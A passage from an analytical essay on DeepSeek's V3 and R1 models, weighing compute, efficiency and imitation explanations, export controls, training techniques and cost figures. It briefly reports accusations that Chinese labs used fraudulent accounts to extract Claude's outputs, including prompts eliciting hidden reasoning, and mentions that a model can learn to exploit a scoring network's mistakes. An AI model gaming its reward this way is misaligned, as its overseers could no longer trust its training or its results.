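Heim's commentary of spring 2025 comes close to this. He had forecast that China would catch up that year, and he argued that comparing individual models was the wrong measure and that the number of AI systems a country can run matters more. He compared compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not in large numbers. This may well be true, and it matters for the economic effects of AI, but it doesn't support the separate claim that chips decide who has the best model.

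Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry who had taken part in the earlier conversation with Heim, thought the controls had badly hurt China's chip industry but had not seriously slowed the improvement of its models. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025), he accepted that larger American clusters might open a gap over the next year or two, but pointed out that the trend of the previous three years suggested the opposite.

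The best reply is that supporters of the compute reading predict a wider gap by a stated time. They did not invent the delay to explain R1, since Heim had described it beforehand. The delay also has limits. The Foundation for American Innovation gave two to three years, which, counted from October 2023, ended in October 2026. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that the critical period would be 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. He thought Chinese chips would probably catch up, but only in 10 to 15 years, so he could not postpone the controls' expected effect indefinitely.

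Amodei's numbers make this a fairly definite forecast. In the essay he wrote that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and in the interview he said the largest lead he could imagine was about two years. If chips decide who leads, and China does not get millions of them, the lag should grow from under 10 months towards two years, with most of that growth visible by the end of 2027. A lag that stayed at several months would be strong evidence against his view. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) still described a Chinese model, Kimi K3, as approaching American frontier performance.

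Supporters of this view could also blame any disappointing result on changes in policy. Amodei's forecast assumes well-enforced controls, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how President Trump scrapped a broad set of chip rules in May 2025 and later relaxed the limits on chips such as the H200. Comparing the lag with the compute that Chinese labs actually have would prevent this. If they obtained plenty of chips, a small lag would be consistent with the compute reading. If they had a tenth of their rivals' compute for several years and stayed only a few months behind, delay would no longer be a good explanation.

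## The view that R1 showed how fast a known result is copied

The efficiency reading explains R1 by DeepSeek's good methods, and the compute reading explains it by DeepSeek having enough chips. On the imitation reading, OpenAI's earlier demonstration that a reasoning model could work matters more. Reproducing a known result takes fewer resources than finding it, so on this reading R1 mainly showed how fast results spread.

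A follower can copy the leader's idea or train on the outputs of the leader's model. OpenAI announced o1 publicly, so the idea was available to DeepSeek. OpenAI also suspects DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, but DeepSeek denies that R1 learned its reasoning that way.

### Why the second attempt costs less

Suppose a lab can think of ten ways to train a reasoning model, only one of them works, and each trial costs $5 million. The lab will need 5.5 trials on average, or $27.5 million, and it has to start without knowing whether any of them will work. If it then reveals enough to rule out eight of the ten, a follower needs only 1.5 trials on average, or $7.5 million.

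OpenAI gave a hint about how it built o1. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) recounts that OpenAI said o1 came from large-scale reinforcement learning and did better when it used more compute to answer. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview.

The hint left DeepSeek with a lot to work out. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper published in Nature in September 2025, describes two methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped. One rewarded the model for each correct step, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was right. The other used tree search, as the Go program AlphaGo did, but it struggled because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. Reinforcement learning itself failed at first, when DeepSeek tried it on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and they began to repeat themselves.

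Many other teams had the same hint. Muennighoff and colleagues list attempts to match o1 with tree search and with several cooperating models, and they credit DeepSeek with reaching o1's level. Four months is therefore how long it took a very good team with a strong base model, and it is weaker evidence that any competent group could have done the same.

### Models trained on R1's answers

Once R1 existed, passing its ability on to smaller models took much less work than developing it. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, without reinforcement learning, to imitate roughly 800,000 samples from R1's own training, about 600,000 of which were reasoning problems with solutions. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 79.8% for R1. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 28.9%, three times as many as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1. But its advantage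 over GPT-4o did not extend to doctoral-level science (33.8% against 49.9%) or programming problems (16.9% against 32.9%), where it did much worse.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without imitating a stronger one. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the 72.6% of the model trained to imitate R1. At this size, copying R1's answers worked better than reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek said copying was also more economical. It added that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which supports the compute reading.

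### The cheap reproductions of early 2025

In the weeks around R1's release, three academic projects seemed to show that reasoning models cost almost nothing. *Sky-T1*, from the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, came out in early January, before R1. *TinyZero*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), then repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a very small scale. At the end of the month, Muennighoff and colleagues, many of them at Stanford, released *s1*.

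| Model | Starting point | Training | Cost | Result | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples, mostly from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ | About $450 | 43.3% on AIME 2024 | Learning without a teacher; o1-preview's science score |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 26 minutes on 16 H100s | 56.7% on AIME 2024 | Learning without a teacher; the level of o1 or R1 |
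| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 base model, 3 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on two arithmetic tasks | Under $30 | Began to search for solutions and check them | Reasoning outside those tasks |

At the price NovaSky paid per chip-hour, s1's training run would have cost about $20. Neither this figure nor NovaSky's own training cost includes pretraining Qwen2.5 or developing the teacher model. Muennighoff and colleagues also had Gemini write solutions to about 59,000 questions before they picked the best 1,000.

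Whether Sky-T1 beat o1-preview on AIME depends on which o1-preview score is used. NovaSky put o1-preview at 40.0%, which left Sky-T1 ahead by one problem out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues put it at 44.6%, which would leave Sky-T1 slightly behind. On doctoral-level science, o1-preview beat both models by more than 13 points.

Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct, yet the model still improved a great deal. It seems to have learned to work at length more than it learned new mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues made it work even longer by blocking its attempts to stop and adding the word "Wait", which often led it to find its own mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from s1 that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained model. If so, training a pretrained model to reason takes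 little compute because pretraining, which takes much more, has already produced the ability.

*TinyZero* aims only to reproduce R1-Zero on multiplication and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Press reports blurred this narrower aim. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, for example, said that the Berkeley researchers claimed to have replicated R1. *TinyZero* is still the only one of the three projects that repeated DeepSeek's own contribution, since the other two trained a model to imitate an existing reasoning model.

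### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

Distillation is ordinary practice. Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate that Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models and that academics distil commercial models for research. OpenAI complains that DeepSeek distilled its models without permission in order to build a competitor. The strength of the imitation reading depends on how much of R1 came from OpenAI.

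The accusation became public nine days after R1's release. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed a group taking a large amount of data in autumn 2024 through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers pay to use. The researchers thought the group might be linked to DeepSeek. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but gave none. OpenAI more cautiously said it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled its models. It told the Financial Times that it had found evidence, but Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* noted that the company had provided no proof.

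Another reason for doubt is that OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so even a huge collection of o1's outputs would not have contained long worked solutions like those Google's model supplied for s1. Final answers could still have been useful, as could text from OpenAI's older models.

DeepSeek's researchers told the Nature paper's referees during peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure it was true, but thought that other labs' replications showed DeepSeek's method could work without such examples. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the claim, because the company has not published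 its training data.

DeepSeek acknowledges that some of OpenAI's outputs reached R1's base model indirectly. It says it trained that model, the base version of V3, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It remains an allegation that DeepSeek gathered these answers on purpose.

The later accusations are more detailed but concern later models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and was using new methods to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.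 Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be a way to get reasoning that a model normally hides. It also says it traced these accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through technical data attached to their requests. Outsiders have only Anthropic's description of that evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

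Anthropic attributed a little over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. That number could still matter, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples. But Anthropic does not connect the exchanges with R1, and a count of exchanges does not measure how much a model gained from them.

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. That date is before R1's release, but the claim covers all six companies, so it does not establish that DeepSeek used such data for R1. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies also called distillation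 the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) objected that the published figures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

China's foreign ministry rejected the charge and told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but added that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. This second argument defends distillation but leaves open whether the six companies used it on American models. In July, Beijing had accused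 American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

### R1-Zero and independent discovery

R1-Zero is awkward for anyone who thinks that DeepSeek simply copied OpenAI's outputs, because it learned to reason without any worked solutions.

One reply is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the base model already does occasionally. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee of the Nature paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the correct answer is among the base model's 15 most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one. V3's guesses were already good, perhaps partly because its web data included other models' answers. R1-Zero's training could then have amplified ways of reasoning that appeared in the output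 of OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so its training data cannot have contained output from o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. On AIME 2025, held after the model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

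This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason better without o1's text. It doesn't rule out help from older models, whose answers were already on the web. The 22.3% score is also far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, although a much smaller model would score lower anyway. Measuring how much V3 benefited from other models' answers would require training a second V3 on data without them, which would cost about as much as training the first.

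DeepSeek could also have taken the idea from OpenAI without using any of its text, and R1-Zero doesn't rule that out. The timing of the Qwen2-Math experiment might help, but DeepSeek's wording leaves it unclear whether it ran the experiment before o1 came out or only used a base model from before then. If it ran the experiment before o1, it was already working on the method when OpenAI announced the model. The four months would then partly reflect parallel research and be weaker evidence of how fast a lab can copy.

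### A steady lag

The imitation reading predicts a steady lag, regardless of how much the leader spends. Suppose the leader reaches a new level every six months and a follower needs five months to reproduce each one. The follower is then always five months late, whether the leader spent $100 million or $1 billion, as long as the copy stays affordable. It also can't overtake the leader by copying alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same prediction in September 2026, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". The distilled models of early 2025 fit this pattern on AIME, where Sky-T1, s1 and DeepSeek's six small models all scored below their teachers.

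Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That is about how long copying would be expected to take, though an average can hide whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

The lag should also lengthen if leaders cut off access to their models' outputs. The size of the increase would depend on what followers were copying. Blocking accounts stops a rival from training on a model's answers, but the rival still learns from the launch that the method works. If the lag barely changed after an effective block, ideas and independent work would have mattered more than outputs.

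It is hard to block rivals from using a model's outputs. Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, pointed out that a company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. If rivals' lag stayed the same after a leaky block, that would therefore prove little. A leader could do more by keeping its best models unreleased, because rivals would then have no outputs to train on and might not know what was possible.

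Chips also complicate the test. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls slow copying too. If the lag widened after the United States tightened its chip rules, that would fit both the compute reading and the imitation reading. A clearer test would be a period in which Chinese labs lost access to American models but kept the same supply of chips. The lag should then grow within months if the imitation reading is right, and hardly change if the compute reading is right.

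## How DeepSeek cut training costs and what the reported figures cover

R1 was cheap to develop mainly because its base model, V3, was cheap to train, and DeepSeek has described in detail how it trained V3. Most of the methods either reduce the computation V3 does for each token or keep its chips from sitting idle while data arrives. The widely quoted figure of $5.576 million covers only V3's last training run, not DeepSeek's total spending.

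### Using a small part of a large model

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, 256 small networks, called experts, replace the usual single large one. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the 8 highest. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score, and includes the output of one further expert that every token uses.

Epoch AI calculated that about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are in the experts that the router chooses from. Each token uses one in 32 of these experts, or about 20 billion parameters. Adding most of the other 18 billion gives the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses per token. If V3 used all 671 billion, training would take about 18 times as much arithmetic per token. But such a model would probably also perform better, so this is not an 18-fold gain in efficiency.

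The design works badly if the router keeps choosing the same experts. The experts are on different chips, so tokens queue for an overused expert while other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that DeepSeek mainly used a correction to the router's scores instead. Suppose expert A scores 0.70 for a token and expert B scores 0.68, but A is overloaded. DeepSeek lowers A's correction slightly after each training step until B receives some of A's tokens. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, and the weight on each expert's output still comes from the original score.

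### Compressing the attention memory

When a language model writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values. This store grows with the length of the text, and reading it often takes more time than the arithmetic.

Multi-head latent attention, which later spread through the Chinese industry, stores one short list of numbers per token, from which the model can recover the keys and values. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes of memory per token, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs 516. For an answer of 32,768 tokens, that is 2.3 gigabytes instead of 17. The saving is 86%, less than the often-quoted 93%, because Llama already uses a simpler method of sharing keys and values.

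However, the chips have to do more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that attention in V3 takes roughly as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens. A smaller Llama model reaches that point at around 50,000 tokens.

The compression mainly helps when a model writes text, so it did little to lower V3's pretraining cost. It matters more for R1, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write millions of answers. V3 can also draft an extra token at each step, which the full model then checks. The draft is right 80% to 90% of the time, and DeepSeek says this makes V3 write 1.8 times as fast.

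### Calculating with 8-bit numbers

Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory those numbers take up. But an 8-bit number can have at most 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin training.

Outliers are the main problem with using 8-bit numbers. A chip must scale a group of numbers to fit the 8-bit range, and the largest number sets the scale. If a group contains 1,000 and 0.001, the small number rounds to zero. DeepSeek therefore divided the numbers into small groups, such as 128 neighbouring values, and gave each group its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group.

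Errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision in the running total, and the error reached almost 2% in one DeepSeek test that added 4,096 products per total. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the subtotal to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive operations, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

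Before using 8-bit training on V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, trained on about a trillion tokens, and compared the results with 16-bit training. The difference in training error stayed below 0.25%, which the company considered within the normal randomness of training. DeepSeek said no earlier large open model had used 8-bit training. But Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading American labs had been using it for some time.

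### Moving data while the chips calculate

A mixture of experts reduces computation but requires chips to send each other more data. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in 8 servers, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back in nearly every layer. The company found that this communication took about as long as the computation.

Epoch AI calculated that if all the data had gone over the network between servers, sending tokens to their experts during the first pass through the model would have taken more than 11 days. With the return trips and the second pass, which determines how to adjust the parameters, communication alone could have taken longer than the entire 55-day run.

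DualPipe, the scheduling method used to train V3, splits the work into small batches so that a chip can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another. If calculation and communication each take an hour, doing them in turn takes two hours and overlapping them perfectly takes one.

DeepSeek also limited how many servers each token could be sent to. A token's 8 experts might otherwise sit in 8 different servers, which would require 8 transfers over the network. V3's router may use experts in at most 4 servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the chips inside pass it on over their own links. Even on the H800, whose internal links Nvidia had slowed, these links were more than three times as fast as the network. This approach used some computing power, because DeepSeek had to assign up to 20 of each chip's processing units to communication.

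### Reinforcement learning without a second model

For R1, DeepSeek used group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). This is the procedure that compares each answer with the others to the same question. For R1-Zero, the reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

Suppose the model writes four answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for having the right format. Answer A earns both points, B and C earn only the format point, and D earns neither. The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

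| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Training makes A more probable and D less probable. B and C are wrong, but their rewards are average for this group, so they have no direct effect. If all four answers earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from the question. DeepSeek also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises it for differing too much from a recent copy of itself.

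The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. This model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The estimate is also difficult to make, because a reasoning model may reverse its conclusion partway through an answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of the second model's estimate.

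GRPO costs less than PPO, the older method, but doesn't necessarily train a better model. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to score answers to reasoning problems, partly because a model can learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes and retraining that network takes more compute.

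### Rebuilding the $5.576 million

V3's training cost is easy to estimate because DeepSeek published the model's size, the amount of training text and the GPU hours used. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek reported that training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 H800s. It then calculated the cost of all the chip-hours by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

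| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Epoch AI tested whether the hours were plausible by calculating V3's utilization, the share of the chips' maximum speed that the training run achieved. Dividing the FLOP by the 2.664 million pretraining hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI took the H800's maximum to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the utilization was about 23%.

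The published hours imply that DeepSeek's chips ran at 23% utilization, which is unimpressive. If DeepSeek had left out most of the hours, the published ones would imply that the chips ran impossibly fast. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for this kind of model, and attributed this to the data traffic between the model's experts.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, published four months later, reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which allows a further check. At that speed, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the original figure. The paper also shows that Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the H800 than DeepSeek used, and that the rule of thumb leaves out some of the arithmetic for attention. These errors nearly cancel, and DeepSeek's own measurements imply utilization of about 20% to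 22% of the 8-bit maximum.

Both sets of figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are correct. Amodei, who accepted the $6 million figure, noted that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million. If an H800 had rented for $3 an hour, it would have cost $8.4 million. Both amounts are still far below $100 million.

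### What R1's reinforcement learning cost

The $5.576 million does not include R1's training, and the first version of the R1 paper gave no cost for it. Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million in chip time. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left out the figure because it would reveal that the company had more chips than its public image suggested.

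DeepSeek published the cost of training R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the paper. The total was 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. DeepSeek used 512 chips, a quarter as many as it used for V3, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 on R1. Adding the $294,000 to V3's cost gives $5.87 million for both final runs.

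If these figures are right, R1's training run did not need a large hidden stock of chips, contrary to what Patel and colleagues suspected. Epoch AI's estimate was about 3.4 times too high, which is fairly close for a calculation from incomplete information. But the settings in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* show that it was this close only because two much larger errors partly cancelled.

| R1-Zero's training | Epoch AI's assumption | Later figures |
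|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | About 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Utilization | 23% | Roughly 1% |
| H800 hours | About 500,000 | 101,000 |

Epoch AI assumed 128 times too many answers per step. It had called this number its biggest source of uncertainty, but thought it might be off by a factor of two. It had taken the number from *DeepSeekMath*, where DeepSeek wrote 64 answers per question and used a "training batch size" of 1,024. Epoch AI read this as 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. In *DeepSeek-R1*, however, 32 questions with 16 answers each make a batch of 512, so the batch size counts answers. If DeepSeek counted the same way in the earlier paper, each step there had only 1,024 answers, and the misreading accounts for a factor of 64 in Epoch AI's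 error.

Epoch AI also assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as efficiently as pretraining did, and it considered a utilization of around 5% unrealistically low. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI thought, the training took about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Spread over 101,000 chip-hours, that is about 1% of the chips' maximum speed, or about 2% if the answers were twice as long.

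Waiting probably explains much of this. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192, and the 10,400 steps required 650 batches, at about 18 minutes each. Epoch AI noted that DeepSeek's public service wrote about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a 32,768-token answer, the maximum length for most of the training, takes about 11 minutes. Many chips may have had little to do while the longest answers finished. DeepSeek also had to move models in and out of the chips' memory between the stages of each batch.

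The low utilization suggests that chip-hours measure the cost of reinforcement learning better than FLOP do. A developer that estimated R1's training time from FLOP alone would budget for roughly a twentieth of the chip-hours it took.

### What the final run leaves out

Final-run cost is the price of the chip time for the successful run. DeepSeek said its figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Gregory Allen told the House committee that hundreds of experiments preceded the final run. He also said the figure left out fine-tuning, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 hours of chip time for it.

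The tests of 8-bit training give a rough idea of how much such experiments can cost. The larger test model was similar to V2, V3's predecessor, which takes about 62% as much arithmetic per token as V3. At V3's speed, training it on a trillion tokens would take around 112,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek had to do this twice, once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit numbers, to compare the results, so this test alone may have cost about $450,000, or 8% of the widely cited figure. According to Patel and colleagues, the months of work on the compressed attention memory also used chip time.

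For R1, DeepSeek first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on its older A100 chips. The $294,000 does not include those experiments.

The reported training cost also excludes staff. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and reported an allegation that it offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. If the average employee cost only $200,000 a year, a number chosen here for illustration, the annual payroll would be $30 million, more than five times the cost of V3's final run.

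The $2 hourly rental price also doesn't show how much DeepSeek had to spend before it could start training. A rental price covers a share of the chip, the building and the electricity for the hours the chip is used. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, so it or its parent company had to buy the chips in advance and pay for them even when they were idle or running failed experiments.

None of this makes the $5.576 million figure false. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to treating one part on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. Their objection applies to people who presented the figure as the total cost of V3, not to DeepSeek, which had stated what it covered.

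### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek has disclosed the chips it used for V3 and R1, but not how many it owned. The best-known estimate comes from Patel and colleagues, who believed it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shared them with its parent company, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Amodei multiplied the same reported number by a rough price per chip to estimate their total cost. He also quoted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant".

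| Claim | Source | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1 | DeepSeek | Its own papers | Covers only the final runs |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips | Patel and colleagues | Anonymous industry sources, according to Allen | Outsiders cannot check it |
| About $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them | Patel and colleagues | Their own analysis | Includes chips that High-Flyer also used |
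| About $1 billion for the Hopper chips | Amodei | The reported 50,000 chips | Does not confirm the number of chips |
| Compliance with export controls | Nvidia | Its own statement | Nvidia sold the chips and gave no number |

Estimates of DeepSeek's spending are uncertain. Patel and colleagues estimated that it spent $1.6 billion on servers, but said they were confident only that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, which reproduces part of their article, puts server spending at about $1.3 billion.

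Amodei said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but later corrected himself. According to Allen, SemiAnalysis counted 50,000 chips made up of 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 A100s from the previous generation. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more" H20s, so some of these may not have arrived. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance, so even all 30,000 would equal fewer than 5,000 H100s. For training, the 50,000 chips would therefore be equivalent to fewer than 25,000 H100s.

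Nvidia's statement is compatible with most of this estimate, because Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s and H20s legally. It conflicts with the estimate on the H100s, which were never legal to sell to Chinese companies. If DeepSeek had 10,000 of them, someone probably smuggled them. But Nvidia may have meant only the chips that trained the released models, which would not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

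Allen said DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any H100s, since admitting to them would mean confessing to breaking American law. He also cited Chinese media reports that it had trained R1 on H100s. V3's training methods are evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for that model, because it put so much work into coping with the H800's slow links between chips. R1 needed only a quarter of V3's cluster for about 12 days, so DeepSeek had little need for banned chips in that run, though it could have used them for research.

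DeepSeek itself described a shortage of chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says that DeepSeek's network could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is consistent with a larger total, since the chips were in several places and included types unsuited to this cluster, but it suggests that DeepSeek could not combine them all for one training run.

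### Millions against billions

The claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions compares the cost of V3's final training run with those companies' entire budgets, which cover research, staff, failed runs, data centres and chips that serve customers. DeepSeek had such costs too, but the $6 million excludes them.

A better comparison is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that Amodei wrote had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Because he gave no exact number, the ratios below use an assumed range of $20 million to $50 million, along with an invented American budget of $5 billion.

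| Comparison | DeepSeek | American company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run with final run | $5.6 million | $20–50 million | About 4 to 9 |
| Number of chips with number of chips | 50,000 | 100,000–150,000 | 2 to 3 |
| Final run with whole budget | $5.6 million | $5 billion | About 900 |

Most of the apparent 900-fold saving therefore comes from the mismatch. A four- to nine-fold saving is still large, though V3 came out later than Sonnet and, according to Amodei, performed worse on some important tasks. Whether the saving was unusually large depends on how fast costs were already falling.

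Amodei thought DeepSeek was not very short of chips because American companies had two to three times as many. If his American figure refers mostly to H100s, that ratio understates the gap in computing power. DeepSeek's Hopper chips would be worth fewer than 25,000 H100s, so the American companies would have had at least four to six times as much computing power.

The $1.6 billion figure is just as misleading as a cost for V3, because DeepSeek could use the same servers for many models and High-Flyer used them for trading. If the two companies had 20,000 H100s and H800s for a full year, they had about 175 million chip-hours, and V3's final run used 1.6% of them. How much of the rest went into research for V3 is unknown, and the model's true cost could be many times higher or lower depending on that amount.

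The $5.87 million figure is a better guide to the cost of repeating R1 than to the cost of inventing it. DeepSeek also had to pay for the experiments that showed which methods worked. A company that already has chips and skilled engineers can read the results in DeepSeek's papers and skip many of those experiments, so its cost would be closer to that of the final run.

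## Whether the saving beat the trend and whether such savings need compute

V3's final training run cost perhaps four to nine times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Whether that is remarkable depends on how fast training normally gets cheaper. A country with few chips may not benefit if labs need a lot of compute to find such savings or to make use of them.

### How fast methods normally improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress have tended to rise without becoming more precise. Amodei's team at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that better methods made training about 1.68 times as efficient each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the figure for 2012 to 2023 at nearly 3, and Amodei guessed in January 2025 that it had reached about 4.

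*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. It then used Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Meta had trained each generation of Llama in several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation show how much extra compute improves capability. The improvement at the frontier that compute could not explain was equivalent to a sixfold saving in compute each year. But estimates based on the three individual generations ranged from no saving to a fiftyfold one.

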